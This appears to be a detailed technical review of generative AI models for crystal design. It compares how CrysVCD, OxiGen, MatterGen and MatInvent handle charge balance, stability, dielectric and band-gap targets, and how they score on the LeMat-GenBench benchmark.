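Known cobalt–tin oxides contain Sn4+. The Materials Project lists CoSnO3 with Co2+ and Sn4+, and researchers have made Co2SnO4, which *In situ or Ex situ Synthesis for Electrochemical Detection of Hydrogen Peroxide* describes as a candidate for batteries and supercapacitors. Tin also occurs as Sn2+, for example in SnO, so CoSnO2 is chemically conceivable. But Sn2+ gives up electrons fairly easily, and Co2+ can take them, so the same atoms could rearrange into cobalt metal and SnO2.

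Cobalt metal and SnO2 are a serious competitor because, by textbook heats of formation, they together have about 0.6 eV less energy than one unit each of CoO and SnO, or 0.15 eV per atom. To lie within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, CoSnO2 would have to be at least 0.05 eV per atom more stable than a mixture of CoO and SnO. This is possible, since oxides often release energy when they combine. But the preprint gives no energy above hull for CoSnO2, and the charge filter can't detect this kind of instability.

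Cheng and colleagues report that CoSnO2 is absent from the Materials Project. It could still be in another large database of calculated crystals, such as OQMD or AFLOW. No one appears to have published a synthesis of it.

The predictor gave CoSnO2 an ε of 62.2, and DFT gave 70.5 along one axis, labelled zz. These numbers are close, but they may measure different things. A crystal can polarize more easily in one direction than in another, so a full description needs values along three axes. GNNOpt's training data contain only the average over the axes, and if CrysVCD's predictor also gives an average, the two other axes would have to average about 58 for DFT to confirm it:

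(3 × 62.2 − 70.5) / 2 = 58

If the x and y components were only 20 each, the average of the three would be 37. By Petousis and colleagues' bounds, a material with many randomly oriented grains would then have an ε between 26 and 37. A device could benefit from the full z component of 70.5 only if the crystal grew with its z axis perpendicular to the layer.

The preprint gives no band gap for CoSnO2 either. With an ε of 62.2, the compound would need a gap of about 2.3 eV to match hafnium dioxide's score. Riebesell and colleagues made two compounds from their search, and one of them, CsTaTeO6, had too small a gap. Its measured ε was 26, but its gap was 1.05 eV instead of the calculated 2.09, and it leaked too much current to be usable. The other, Bi2Zr2O7, met their targets with an ε of 20.5 and a gap of 2.27 eV.

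Cobalt makes the DFT value less certain. Co2+ has seven d electrons, some of them unpaired, so its compounds are usually magnetic. Takigawa and colleagues excluded magnetic oxides from their search because the calculated ε can depend strongly on the assumed arrangement of the magnetic moments and on a correction the researcher chooses. Cheng and colleagues do not describe these settings for CoSnO2.

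Calculated values can also differ from measured ones in nonmagnetic materials. Petousis and colleagues found an average deviation of 19 percent, but individual deviations can be much larger when ε is high. For Y2Ti2O7, an oxide of yttrium and titanium, Takigawa and colleagues calculated an ε of about 105, while the measured value is 54. A chip material must also withstand manufacturing. Some oxides with a very high ε, such as barium titanate, need processing temperatures that make them hard to combine with silicon circuits.

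### Soft vibrations

The ionic part of ε depends on the same vibrations that determine phonon stability. An electric field that pushes the ions with a force F adds −FQ to the energy of a displacement Q along a vibration with frequency ω, so the total is

U(Q) = ½ω²Q² − FQ

This is lowest at Q = F/ω². The same field therefore moves the ions four times as far if the frequency is half as high, just as a weight stretches a soft spring further than a stiff one. Adding up all the vibrations gives the formula that Takigawa and colleagues use, here in simplified form:

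ε(ionic) = (4π/V) × Σ Z²/ω²

V is the volume of the unit cell, and Z measures how much charge each vibration displaces. Only vibrations in which every cell moves in the same way contribute. Phonon stability requires a positive ω², but a smaller ω² gives a higher ε(ionic), which grows without limit as ω² approaches zero. When ω² is negative, the frequency is imaginary and the formula no longer applies. Petousis and colleagues label crystals with imaginary frequencies in these vibrations as potentially ferroelectric, meaning that they may distort into a form with a permanent polarization.

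*Colossal dielectric constants in transition-metal oxides* (2010) gives numbers for a simple case, a single vibration of Ti4+ against O2−. This vibration adds about (72/f)² to the dielectric constant, where f is its frequency in terahertz. The table also shows how a small error in the frequency affects the result.

| Frequency (THz) | Ionic contribution to ε | Contribution if the frequency is 0.5 THz lower |
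|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 14 |
| 10 | 52 | 57 |
| 5 | 207 | 256 |
| 2 | 1,296 | 2,304 |

In this example, CrysVCD's target of ε = 50 requires a frequency of about 10 THz, which is far from instability. The conflict with stability becomes severe only at much higher values of ε, or when the ions carry less charge and so need a softer vibration to reach the same ε.

Large effective charges can avoid the conflict. *Discovery of highly-polarizable semiconductors BaZrS3 and Ba3Zr2S7* (2020) lists them as a source of high ionic response, along with low frequencies and a larger number of vibrations. In strontium titanate, a moving titanium ion displaces as much charge as if it carried +7.26, although its oxidation state is +4. Such large charges are common in compounds of metal ions with empty d orbitals, such as Ti4+ and Ta5+, and 29 of the 31 oxides that Takigawa and colleagues found contain such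 an ion. Neither Co2+ nor Sn2+ is an ion of this type. The high ε of CoSnO2 may therefore come from a soft vibration, which would suggest poor stability, or from the electronic part, which would suggest a narrow gap. Cheng and colleagues report neither separate ionic and electronic parts nor a phonon test for this compound.

### Selecting for stability and a high dielectric constant

Errors in calculated vibrations matter most for the softest crystals. Takigawa and colleagues tested four machine-learned potentials on 928 oxides, and each classified between 62 and 89 of them as unstable, including some that DFT had found stable. A strict phonon filter based on a potential can therefore discard some of the best dielectrics. Selecting for a high predicted ε risks keeping unstable crystals, because it favours those with vibrations so soft that a small error can hide an instability.

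One solution is to test stability first and calculate ε only for the crystals that pass. *High dielectric ternary oxides from crystal structure prediction and high-throughput screening* describes a search that kept only structures that were within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull and had a band gap above 0.1 eV. It then removed those in which any vibration that contributes to ε had an imaginary frequency above about 0.24 THz. This cutoff is 24 times looser than CrysVCD's, so it allows for more numerical error in soft crystals.

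CrysVCD accepts several targets at once, so a user could also ask for phonon stability and an ε of 50 together during generation. Cheng and colleagues do not report results from such a run. Mouyang Cheng told MIT News that meeting two goals more than 50 percent of the time is hard, but there is no comparable figure for the dielectric search. The 68 percent phonon stability from the earlier test can't replace one, because it covers only one of the two goals. If half of a batch reached the target for ε and 68 percent passed the phonon test, as few as 18 percent might do both. The share would tend to be low if the high ε values came mainly from soft vibrations.

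Any joint rate would also depend on which crystals are in the denominator. Takigawa and colleagues started with 8,717 oxides, used fast models to select 142, and confirmed 31 with more accurate calculations. Those 31 were 0.4 percent of the starting pool but 22 percent of the 142 selected.

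## OxiGen: charge balance inside the diffusion model

OxiGen keeps the charges balanced while it generates a structure, whereas CrysVCD settles them beforehand. John and colleagues at Imperial College London published OxiGen in 2026. It is a modified version of MatterGen, so it generates the atoms, their positions and the lattice together.

The researchers wanted to correct a weakness that energy calculations can miss. Most generated formulas can be charge-balanced, but many only with rare oxidation states. An extreme case is TbSmF30, which Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) point to in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* It is one of almost 400,000 predicted crystals that GNoME, a Google project, listed as stable in 2023. With terbium and samarium at +3 and fluorine at −1, the charges add up to 3 + 3 − 30 = −24. The predicted structure contains many F2 molecules, a feature unknown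 in real fluorides.

### Atoms with oxidation states

OxiGen's vocabulary has 428 species, each an element with an oxidation state, such as Fe2+ or Fe3+. They cover 90 elements, including lanthanides, which CrysVCD leaves out. Metals can also have an oxidation state of zero, for use in alloys.

The network that places the atoms also receives these oxidation states, so it can learn how they affect bond lengths. Yin and Xiao (2025), in *Oxidation states in solids from data-driven paradigms*, analysed the bonds in a large set of crystal structures. For vanadium with six neighbours, bonds to oxygen were 1.89 to 1.95 Å long for V5+ and 1.99 to 2.07 Å for V3+. CrysVCD's structure model seems not to use oxidation states, so it would have to infer such differences.

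John and colleagues labelled MP-20 with a network they had trained on experimental crystals with known oxidation states. They tested the network on 2,782 crystals whose compositions were absent from its training data. It labelled every atom correctly in 92.8 percent of them when it treated each atom separately, and in 96.0 percent when the oxidation states also had to sum to zero. The labelled version of MP-20 has 25,536 training structures, compared with 15,790 for CrysVCD.

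### Revealing the atoms

OxiGen keeps MatterGen's network design and its way of adding noise to the positions and lattice, but it adds noise to the species by masking them. During training, the program replaces the species of more and more atoms with a blank marker until none is visible. Generation starts with every atom masked and takes 1,000 steps. At each step, the network uses the partly formed crystal to predict how likely each species is at each masked site. The program then draws a species for each of these sites, reveals a few of them at random and masks the rest again. A revealed atom keeps its species for the rest of the run. About halfway through, roughly half the atoms have a species, while the lattice and positions are still changing.

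Drawing each species separately would often give an unbalanced crystal. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) describes the same problem for text. Both "1." and ".1" are valid numbers, but a program that picks the two characters independently can produce "..", which is not. Dang and Ermon independently developed essentially the same solution as John and colleagues.

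The solution is to draw all the species together from a restricted distribution. If pᵢ(sᵢ) is the network's probability for species sᵢ at site i, a complete assignment has the probability

p(s₁, …, s_N) = p₁(s₁) × … × p_N(s_N) / Z

if its charges sum to zero, and a probability of zero otherwise. Z is the sum of the products for all balanced assignments, so dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to 1.

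### A four-atom example

Suppose a cell has four atoms, and an earlier step has revealed atom 3 as O2−. The network gives atom 1 a 60 percent chance of being Fe2+ and a 40 percent chance of being Fe3+. It gives atom 2 a 70 percent chance of being Li+ and a 30 percent chance of being Fe2+, and atom 4 an 80 percent chance of being O2− and a 20 percent chance of being F−. The table shows the running total of charge after each atom.

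| Atoms 1 to 4 | Running total | Probability if drawn separately | Probability with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fe2+, Li+, O2−, O2− | 2, 3, 1, −1 | 33.6% | 0 |
| Fe2+, Li+, O2−, F− | 2, 3, 1, 0 | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Fe2+, Fe2+, O2−, O2− | 2, 4, 2, 0 | 14.4% | 31.9% |
| Fe2+, Fe2+, O2−, F− | 2, 4, 2, 1 | 3.6% | 0 |
| Fe3+, Li+, O2−, O2− | 3, 4, 2, 0 | 22.4% | 49.6% |
| Fe3+, Li+, O2−, F− | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 5.6% | 0 |
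| Fe3+, Fe2+, O2−, O2− | 3, 5, 3, 1 | 9.6% | 0 |
| Fe3+, Fe2+, O2−, F− | 3, 5, 3, 2 | 2.4% | 0 |

The first row combines the most likely species at each site, but it has a charge of −1. Only three rows have a total charge of zero. Their probabilities add up to Z = 0.452, and dividing each probability by Z gives the last column. LiFeO2 is now the most likely result, but the program can still draw either of the other two.

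Larger cells have too many possible assignments to list. With 428 possible species for each atom, a 20-atom cell has about 4 × 10⁵². But the program only needs to track the running total of charge. For example, Fe2+ with Fe2+ and Fe3+ with Li+ both total +4, so the same choices for the remaining atoms balance the charge in either case. The possible totals and the rules for moving between them form a finite-state automaton. Dynamic programming solves the problem once for each total and reuses the answer.

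The program works backwards from the last atom. Let Bᵢ(c) be the probability that the atoms after atom i bring a running total of c to zero. From +1, only F− at atom 4 works, and from +2 only O2−, so B₃(1) = 0.2 and B₃(2) = 0.8, while B₃(3) = 0. Atom 3 always subtracts 2, so B₂(3) = 0.2, B₂(4) = 0.8 and B₂(5) = 0. The earlier values follow:

B₁(2) = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38

B₁(3) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56

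Z = B₀(0) = 0.6 × 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.452

The program then draws the species in order. If the running total before atom i is c, a species s with charge z has the probability

pᵢ(s) × Bᵢ(c + z) / Bᵢ₋₁(c)

For Fe3+ at atom 1, this is 0.4 × 0.56 / 0.452, or 49.6 percent. If the program draws Fe3+, the remaining atoms must be Li+ and then O2− to complete the cell. If it draws Fe2+, atom 2 has a 63 percent chance of being Fe2+ and a 37 percent chance of being Li+.

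A cell of 20 atoms needs roughly two million multiplications per step, which is little work for a modern processor. The order of the atoms does not change the sum. Because every revealed atom comes from a balanced assignment, the program can always find a balanced way to fill the remaining sites.

### Matching the oxidation states of real materials

John and colleagues compared OxiGen with five other crystal generators, DiffCSP, MatterGen, FlowMM, OMatG and Crystalite. They trained each model five times on their labelled data and generated 10,240 crystals per run. They did not include CrysVCD as a baseline, although they cite it as related work.

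In the table, a formula is valid if it passes the researchers' stricter version of the SMACT test. The frequency score measures how common the oxidation states a compound needs are in experimental crystals. If a compound needs one state that accounts for 81 percent of its element's records and another that accounts for 25 percent, it scores √(0.81 × 0.25), or 45 percent. The goal is to match the test crystals' score, not exceed it, since a model could score higher by avoiding all unusual chemistry. Both measures exclude alloys.

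| Source of crystals | Valid formulas | Frequency score | Stable, unique and novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP-20 test crystals | 91.7% | 53.8% | – |
| DiffCSP | 78.5% | 35.7% | 18.2% |
| MatterGen | 81.2% | 37.9% | 24.5% |
| FlowMM | 79.9% | 37.3% | 13.9% |
| OMatG | 82.3% | 43.1% | 19.0% |
| Crystalite | 82.7% | 42.5% | 22.8% |
| OxiGen | 90.7% | 53.0% | 26.4% |

OxiGen nearly matches the test crystals on both measures. Its validity is below 100 percent because it guarantees only that the charges sum to zero, while the validity test also rejects mixed valence and checks which elements have the negative charges.

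Some of this agreement is built in, because the researchers took OxiGen's charged species from the same table of experimental records that the validity test uses, and required more records for each species than the test does. The other generators had no such list. But a comparison of three versions of the model shows that the list alone has little effect.

| Version | Valid formulas | Frequency score | Stable | Novel | Stable, unique and novel |
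|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements only | 81.1% | 37.8% | 47.5% | 74.7% | 25.2% |
| Species, no constraint | 82.3% | 40.5% | 49.7% | 73.2% | 26.1% |
| Species with the constraint (OxiGen) | 90.7% | 53.0% | 52.6% | 70.7% | 26.4% |

Without the constraint, only 39 percent of the crystals had oxidation states that summed to zero. Many of the others had formulas that could balance, but with different and often rarer states than the model had assigned. The constraint makes the model generate a formula that balances with states to which it assigns high probability, which probably explains the large rise in the frequency score.

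### A small gain in new stable crystals

OxiGen has the highest rate of stable, unique and novel crystals of the six models, but charge balance contributes little to its lead. It beats MatterGen by 1.8 percentage points, of which about 0.7 come from a different masking procedure and 0.9 from using species. The charge-balance constraint adds only 0.3, well within the variation of about one point between training runs, because it makes more crystals stable but fewer of them novel, and the two effects nearly cancel. Mastej and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they rewarded a generator for using common oxidation states.

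Under the rules of Betala and colleagues, 26.7 percent of OxiGen's crystals were metastable, unique and novel, the highest rate among the models compared. Those rules include charge balance in the validity check.

OxiGen's stability rate was 52.6 percent, compared with 85 percent for CrysVCD. Both studies used MatterSim and a threshold of 0.1 eV per atom, but CrysVCD's figure comes from a model fine-tuned for stability. John and colleagues also used a larger set of competing phases, which can only lower the hull and make the test harder. They did not test phonon stability.

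### Requesting a band gap

The advantage is larger when users ask for an unusual property. John and colleagues fine-tuned OxiGen on band gaps in the same way as MatterGen and generated 1,024 crystals with each model for each of four target band gaps. OxiGen's share of valid formulas stayed high as the target rose, unlike MatterGen's.

| Target band gap | Stable, unique and novel: MatterGen | Stable, unique and novel: OxiGen | Band-gap error: MatterGen | Band-gap error: OxiGen |
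|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 eV | 33.6% | 35.8% | 1.12 eV | 1.14 eV |
| 3 eV | 31.1% | 43.6% | 1.72 eV | 1.32 eV |
| 5 eV | 31.5% | 43.0% | 2.19 eV | 1.49 eV |
| 7 eV | 35.2% | 41.9% | 2.62 eV | 2.13 eV |

The errors are root-mean-square differences between the target band gap and the one another neural network predicted for each crystal. For the 7 eV target, OxiGen typically missed by about 2 eV. A crystal could count as stable, unique and novel whatever its band gap, so the share that met both goals is unknown. The researchers fine-tuned each model only once. They also did not repeat the test without the constraint, so the species labels may account for part of the improvement.

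### Filtering and constrained generation

Both methods add little computation. OxiGen's constraint lengthens generation by 6.5 percent, from about 2.4 to 2.6 seconds per crystal. Even if 99 percent of CrysVCD's formulas failed its filter, CrysVCD would need only about 500 short formula-generation steps for each formula it kept.

Discarding finished crystals takes more computation, and how much more depends on the test. The unconstrained species version needs about 2.6 full runs per accepted crystal (1 / 0.39) if the model's own oxidation states must balance, but about 1.2 (1 / 0.823) if any valid assignment is accepted. OxiGen needs nearly as much computation per crystal that passes the second test, because each run takes 6.5 percent longer and 9 percent of its formulas fail. Its main benefit over filtering is therefore more realistic chemistry.

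OxiGen can also adapt the formula to the structure. If the sites revealed so far leave room for a small, highly charged ion, the network can favour one and the program can balance its charge elsewhere in the cell. CrysVCD's structure model can't do this, but its users can inspect the formula before running diffusion, while OxiGen's final formula may not be known until late in the run.

A filter also preserves the relative probabilities of the balanced formulas, so if the formula model proposes one twice as often as another, it is still twice as common after filtering. OxiGen samples exactly from the restricted distribution at each step, but its finished crystals need not have the same proportions as the balanced crystals from an unconstrained model. Dang and Ermon explain that, for text, sampling exactly from the valid outputs of an unconstrained model is intractable, so they also apply the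 constraint step by step.

CrysVCD is easier than OxiGen to combine with existing models, because its formula stage can supply formulas to a structure prediction program without retraining that program. OxiGen's approach requires labelled training data, a new vocabulary and a retrained generator that predicts probabilities for each site. John and colleagues expect the approach to transfer to other generators with few changes to the network, but they have shown it only with MatterGen's network.

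The published version of OxiGen also has the fixed level of strictness that Mastej and colleagues criticize in CrysVCD. A user could probably make OxiGen stricter by blocking rare species during generation, much as it already blocks certain elements, but allowing species outside its vocabulary would require retraining.

### The limits of integer charges

John and colleagues acknowledge that OxiGen may exclude or misdescribe materials without clear whole-number oxidation states. Yin and Xiao attribute the problem to the lack of a fundamental physical law for dividing a crystal's electrons among its atoms, so assigning whole numbers always involves some convention.

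Even a compound with integer oxidation states can cause difficulty. *Generalized valences and oxidation scores for solids* discusses In4Br7, for which published sources disagree about indium's oxidation states. The original analysis found both In+ and In3+. The charges of four such ions always add up to an even number, so they can't balance seven Br−. Two formula units can balance with five In+ and three In3+, but they contain 22 atoms, more than any cell in MP-20. To balance a smaller cell, OxiGen would need another indium state, such as In2+.

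The training labels may also be wrong. The labelling network made at least one mistake in 4 percent of its test crystals, and labels can be wrong even when the charges balance. When the researchers applied the same network to OxiGen's finished crystals, its labels matched OxiGen's for every atom in only 72 percent of them. Either model could be wrong in the other 28 percent.

Charge balance is only one part of chemical validity. OxiGen does not check that the more electron-attracting elements have the negative charges, or that an atom's oxidation state suits its neighbours. For example, Mg2H6 would balance with five hydrogen atoms at −1 and one at +1. The training data contain no such assignments, so the model should rarely propose one.

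The constraint would exclude TbSmF30, but it would accept another GNoME entry that Cheetham and Seshadri criticize, TbSmSeO2. Its charges balance, with terbium and samarium at +3 and selenium and oxygen at −2. However, the predicted structure puts terbium and samarium on separate sites, and the two ions are so similar that they would almost certainly mix at random in a real crystal.

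## MatterGen and MatInvent: stability from data and reward

A generator can also learn chemistry from its training examples, without written rules. Cheng and colleagues accept in their preprint that a model can learn charge balance from a large enough dataset, but add that current models still propose implausible compounds. The main attraction of this approach is that it allows exceptions. CrysVCD's whole-number oxidation states rule out caesium superoxide, whereas a model trained on similar crystals could propose it. A model that learns from data can also cover the lanthanides without a list of their oxidation states.

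Microsoft's MatterGen relies on data in this way. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues trained it on 607,683 crystals, about 38 times as many as CrysVCD had. The crystals come from the Materials Project and Alexandria, another large database of calculated structures. *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, published in *Nature* in January 2025, describes MatterGen and its training.

### Atoms, positions and lattice in one run

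MatterGen generates a whole crystal in one diffusion run, as OxiGen does, but does not add up the charges. In training, the program masks the atom types while it shifts the atoms and distorts the lattice. A fractional shift of 0.05 along an edge moves an atom by 0.2 Å in a cell 4 Å wide, but by 0.5 Å in a cell 10 Å wide, so the program uses smaller fractional shifts in larger cells. The lattice drifts towards a cube with the average atomic density of the training data, so generation starts from a cell of reasonable volume.

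To steer the model towards a property, the researchers add adapter modules, small trainable components that adjust each layer's output according to a property label. They train these on labelled crystals, then apply classifier-free guidance, as in CrysVCD. They used 605,000 labels for magnetic density, 42,000 for band gap and only 5,000 for bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression. Even with so few labels for bulk modulus, they used MatterGen to find 106 stable, unique and novel crystals with a bulk modulus above 400 gigapascals (GPa) in 180 DFT calculations. Screening existing candidates found 40, and the labelled dataset contained two.

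### Stability and novelty

Zeni and colleagues used DFT to test 1,024 crystals from MatterGen's base model. They found that 78 percent were within 0.1 eV per atom of the Materials Project hull and 13 percent were below it. The shares were 75 and 3 percent against a hull built from 850,384 structures. CrysVCD's 85 percent is higher, but it was calculated with MatterSim, for a model fine-tuned for stability. MatterGen came fairly close without a charge rule or a stability target.

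About 61 percent of MatterGen's crystals were new. The first 1,000 were all different, and 52 percent were still unique after it had generated 10 million. The model also reproduced more than 2,000 experimentally known crystals that weren't in its training data, which is good evidence that it learned some chemistry.

The researchers also trained a version on MP-20 alone. It produced 60 percent more stable, unique and novel crystals than earlier models such as DiffCSP, and training on the larger dataset added a further 70 percent. Together, the two gains amount to about 2.7 times as many such crystals (1.6 × 1.7), with the larger dataset contributing slightly more than the new design.

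Some regularities, such as symmetry, are harder to learn. In *Orbitol*, Žugec, Rosenthal and colleagues (2026) found that 26.4 percent of MatterGen's crystals have the lowest possible symmetry, compared with only 1.7 percent of crystals in MP-20. In these crystals, only the repetition of the cell maps the crystal onto itself. Zeni and colleagues acknowledge this bias toward low symmetry.

### The dispute over TaCr2O6

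To test MatterGen in the laboratory, its developers generated 8,192 crystals for each of four bulk modulus targets. They filtered these for novelty, energy above hull and phonon stability, and kept only those containing oxygen. That left 75, from which experts chose four. One synthesis succeeded, producing an oxide that the researchers identified as TaCr2O6. In the predicted crystal, tantalum and chromium have separate sites, but in the sample they were mixed at random.

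The target was 200 GPa. The researchers measured the sample's Young's modulus E, its stiffness when stretched or pressed in one direction, and converted it to the bulk modulus K with

K = E / (3 × (1 − 2ν))

where ν, the Poisson ratio, describes how much a material narrows when stretched. They took ν = 0.30 from DFT. The highest of four measurements gave 169 GPa, within 20 percent of the target, and the average was 158 GPa, which is 21 percent below it. They preferred the highest value because the powder sample was probably not fully dense. The result also depends on ν. A value of 0.25 would turn 169 GPa into 135.

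When Microsoft announced MatterGen, it called TaCr2O6 "a novel material", with a caveat about disorder. MatterGen's novelty check includes an algorithm that detects when two ordered crystals could represent the same disordered one.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, disputes both the novelty and the composition of the sample. Chemists described TaCrO4, a disordered oxide with the same arrangement of atoms, in the early 1970s. Its crystal structure is in the database that MatterGen's developers used to check novelty, and three ordered versions are in the training data. Tantalum and chromium can replace each other over a wide range of proportions in this structure, so TaCr2O6 would be a new composition in a known series. TaCrO4 also has a reported bulk modulus of 181 GPa, higher than the new sample's.

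Juelsholt also reanalysed the published X-ray data. The original fit assumed that the atoms do not vibrate, which is physically impossible. Vibration weakens the X-ray signal, and a fit that ignores it can reproduce the weaker signal by replacing heavy tantalum with lighter chromium. With vibration included, tantalum made up 43 percent of the metal atoms in the new crystal, compared with 33 percent in TaCr2O6 and 50 percent in TaCrO4. The share of leftover chromium oxide rose from 2 to 10 percent of the sample's weight. Both analyses imply roughly two chromium atoms per tantalum atom in the sample as a whole, but they differ in how much of the chromium entered the new crystal.

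Oxidation states favour the older compound. With the usual Ta5+ and Cr3+, the sums are

TaCrO4: 1(+5) + 1(+3) + 4(−2) = 0

TaCr2O6: 1(+5) + 2(+3) + 6(−2) = −1

The charges in TaCr2O6 can balance only if an element takes a less common oxidation state, for instance if one chromium atom is Cr4+. A rule favouring common states would have ranked the known compound first.

The evidence against novelty is strong because it comes from published structures rather than a single fit. The exact composition is less certain. Juelsholt had no description of the X-ray instrument, concedes that the new value could also be wrong, and suggests measuring the sample again. Juelsholt did not contact MatterGen's developers before publication, and they do not appear to have published a reply.

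### Newer models

Other models have since improved on MatterGen's results. *Crys-JEPA* (2026) describes a method that screens generated crystals with a fast model of their energies and then refines the promising ones. With the same large training set and DFT checks, 64.1 percent of the method's crystals were stable, unique and novel, compared with 40.1 percent of MatterGen's.

Gains on MP-20 have been smaller. *Crystalite* (2026) reports a rate of 24.3 percent for its own model and 23.8 percent for MatterGen, and OxiGen's lead was about two percentage points.

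### How MatInvent learns from rewards

MatterGen's adapters need labelled crystals, which are scarce for many properties. *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced MatInvent, a method from the Swiss university EPFL that instead calculates the property for crystals the model has just generated. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work on 26 November 2026. Junwu Chen said in *AI designs new materials with fewer calculations* (Papageorgiou, 2026) that for most important properties "there simply isn't enough data to train a generative model directly".

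MatInvent starts with a trained diffusion model, usually MatterGen, and repeats a round of steps. The model generates a batch of crystals, and a machine-learned potential relaxes them. The program keeps only those that are unique, novel and within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. It picks some of these at random, calculates the desired property and gives each crystal a reward r that is higher the closer the property is to the target. In the comparison with MatterGen, this took 16 DFT calculations per round.

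The better half of these crystals then serve as training examples, along with 10 drawn from a store of the 100 best so far. The program adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −α × r × Σ log p + β × (λ − r) × Σ KL

where both sums run over all the denoising steps that produced the crystal. In the first term, p is the probability that the model gives to a step. Lowering the loss raises this probability, and does so more strongly for crystals with a high reward. In the second term, KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the original model, so this term discourages it from forgetting what it learned about crystals in general. The constants α and β set the balance between the two terms.

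The constant λ is slightly larger than the highest possible reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ is 1.1, a crystal with a reward of 0.9 has a weight of 0.2 in the second term, while one with a reward of 0.2 has a weight of 0.9. The model can therefore move away from its starting point more easily for high-reward crystals than for low-reward ones.

To stop the model from collecting rewards by repeating one good crystal, the program gives the full reward for the first three occurrences of a composition, a reduced reward for the next two, and none after that. It also removes penalized crystals from the store.

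### How many calculations MatInvent saves

Chen and colleagues compared MatInvent with MatterGen's adapters on two targets. Each trained model could use up to 250 DFT calculations to find stable, unique and novel crystals that met the target.

| Target | Training calculations: MatterGen | Training calculations: MatInvent | Crystals found: MatterGen | Crystals found: MatInvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
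| Band gap of 3.0 ± 0.1 eV | 42,000 | 1,600 | 11 | 43 |
| Magnetic density above 0.2 per Å³ | 605,000 | 1,600 | 23 | 27 |

MatInvent needed 26 and 378 times fewer calculations for training than MatterGen. However, MatterGen's labels came from existing datasets, so a researcher who already has them needs no new calculations to train it. At the hit rates in the table, MatterGen needs about 23 new calculations for each crystal with the right band gap and MatInvent about 6, but MatInvent first needs 1,600 for training. MatInvent would need fewer new calculations in total after about 95 crystals, or after roughly 1,000 for the magnetic target. If no labels exist, MatInvent needs far fewer from the start.

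MatInvent can also combine targets. For magnets without scarce elements, the reward was the lower of two scores, one for magnetic density and one for supply risk, so a high score on one could not offset a low score on the other. In 200 DFT calculations, MatInvent found 14 suitable crystals and MatterGen found 11.

The targets in a search for dielectrics were a band gap above 3 eV, a dielectric constant above 30 and a product of the two above 210, about the level of tetragonal hafnium dioxide. The rewards in this search came from neural networks. Chen and colleagues then checked the 200 highest-ranked crystals with DFT, and 17 met all three targets. More than 95 percent had the required band gap, but only about 20 percent had the required dielectric constant, which the researchers attribute to a poor predictor of that constant. CrysVCD's dielectric search used a similar kind of predictor.

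### Rewards compared with CrysVCD's feedback loop

CrysVCD's developers ran their loop once, while MatInvent typically needs about 60 rounds. CrysVCD also learns from unstable crystals. MatInvent discards them before assigning rewards, so it learns about stability only indirectly, from examples that have all passed the filter. Even so, MatInvent raised the share of stable, unique and novel crystals from 38.7 percent to more than 45 percent for most targets.

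MatInvent's filter also requires novelty, so the model gains nothing by copying known crystals, whereas CrysVCD's stability labels do not prevent copying. However, a trained CrysVCD model can accept different target values, while MatInvent needs a new training run for each goal. Neither loop corrects errors in the potential used to assess stability, and MatInvent's hull filter does not test phonons.

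The two methods are compatible. A developer could add charge balance to MatInvent's filter or reward, much as Mastej and colleagues rewarded a diffusion model for common oxidation states.

### LeMat-GenBench and its charge test

LeMat-GenBench, a benchmark that Betala and colleagues introduced in December 2025, compares generators under identical rules. They tested 12 models but not CrysVCD, whose preprint had come out about five months earlier. No CrysVCD result on the benchmark appears to have been published since.

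Before testing stability, the benchmark checks charge balance in up to four steps:

1. The crystal passes if either of two programs classifies it as a metal.
2. Otherwise, a program tries to work out balanced oxidation states from the crystal's structure.
3. If this fails, perhaps because the atoms are badly placed, the benchmark looks for a balanced combination of states recorded in two large databases. Any combination is enough, however rare.
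4. As a last resort, it allows every oxidation state ever observed for each element. The crystal passes only if elements that attract electrons more strongly tend to have the lower states.

In a sample of database crystals, 94.3 percent passed the benchmark's validity checks and 82.7 percent passed a strict SMACT test. Many of the crystals that passed only the benchmark's checks contained lanthanides, actinides or elements with several oxidation states.

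### Stability against novelty

The table shows results for five of the models and three comparison sets.

| Source of crystals | Charge-balanced | Novel | Metastable | Metastable, unique and novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 95.9% | 70.5% | 36.0% | 15.8% |
| DiffCSP | 96.2% | 66.2% | 32.2% | 9.3% |
| PLaID++ | 96.0% | 24.2% | 67.6% | 7.8% |
| ADiT | 99.0% | 26.0% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
| Crystal-GFN | 58.3% | 51.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
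| Known patterns filled at random | 99.0% | 94.5% | 15.8% | 14.1% |
| Ions swapped in known compounds | 99.3% | 1.4% | 78.9% | 1.2% |
| Experimentally known crystals | 97.1% | 3.7% | 63.2% | 2.3% |

PLaID++, a language model trained with feedback on stability, produces nearly twice as many metastable crystals as MatterGen but half as many that are also unique and novel. Swapping ions in known stable compounds gives the highest share of metastable crystals, but almost all the results are already in the reference database.

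These rates depend heavily on the benchmark's rules. When Betala and colleagues relaxed all crystals with a single potential, DiffCSP's share of metastable, unique and novel crystals rose from 8.2 to 19.4 percent. MatterGen's novelty was 83.1 percent when they compared its crystals only with MP-20. Because all 12 models were trained on MP-20, the results do not show the benefit of MatterGen's larger dataset.

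Newer models score higher here too. Žugec and colleagues report 19.0 percent for Orbitol, which generates crystals with a chosen symmetry, though below OxiGen's 26.7 percent.

### Whether a charge rule would still help

A charge rule could improve MatterGen's results only slightly, because its crystals already pass the benchmark's lenient charge test almost as often as experimentally known ones. If its developers could discard the failing 4.1 percent before running diffusion, the share of metastable, unique and novel crystals would rise from 15.8 to about 16.5 percent (15.8 / 0.959). ADiT's crystals pass more often, but it finds far fewer new metastable ones.

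Training a model to pass the charge test can also raise its score without producing very stable crystals. *Let CSP Be Your ANCHOR* (2026) describes a search method trained against the benchmark's validity filter. Its share of metastable, unique and novel crystals reached 26.0 percent, but none of the new crystals was on or below the hull.

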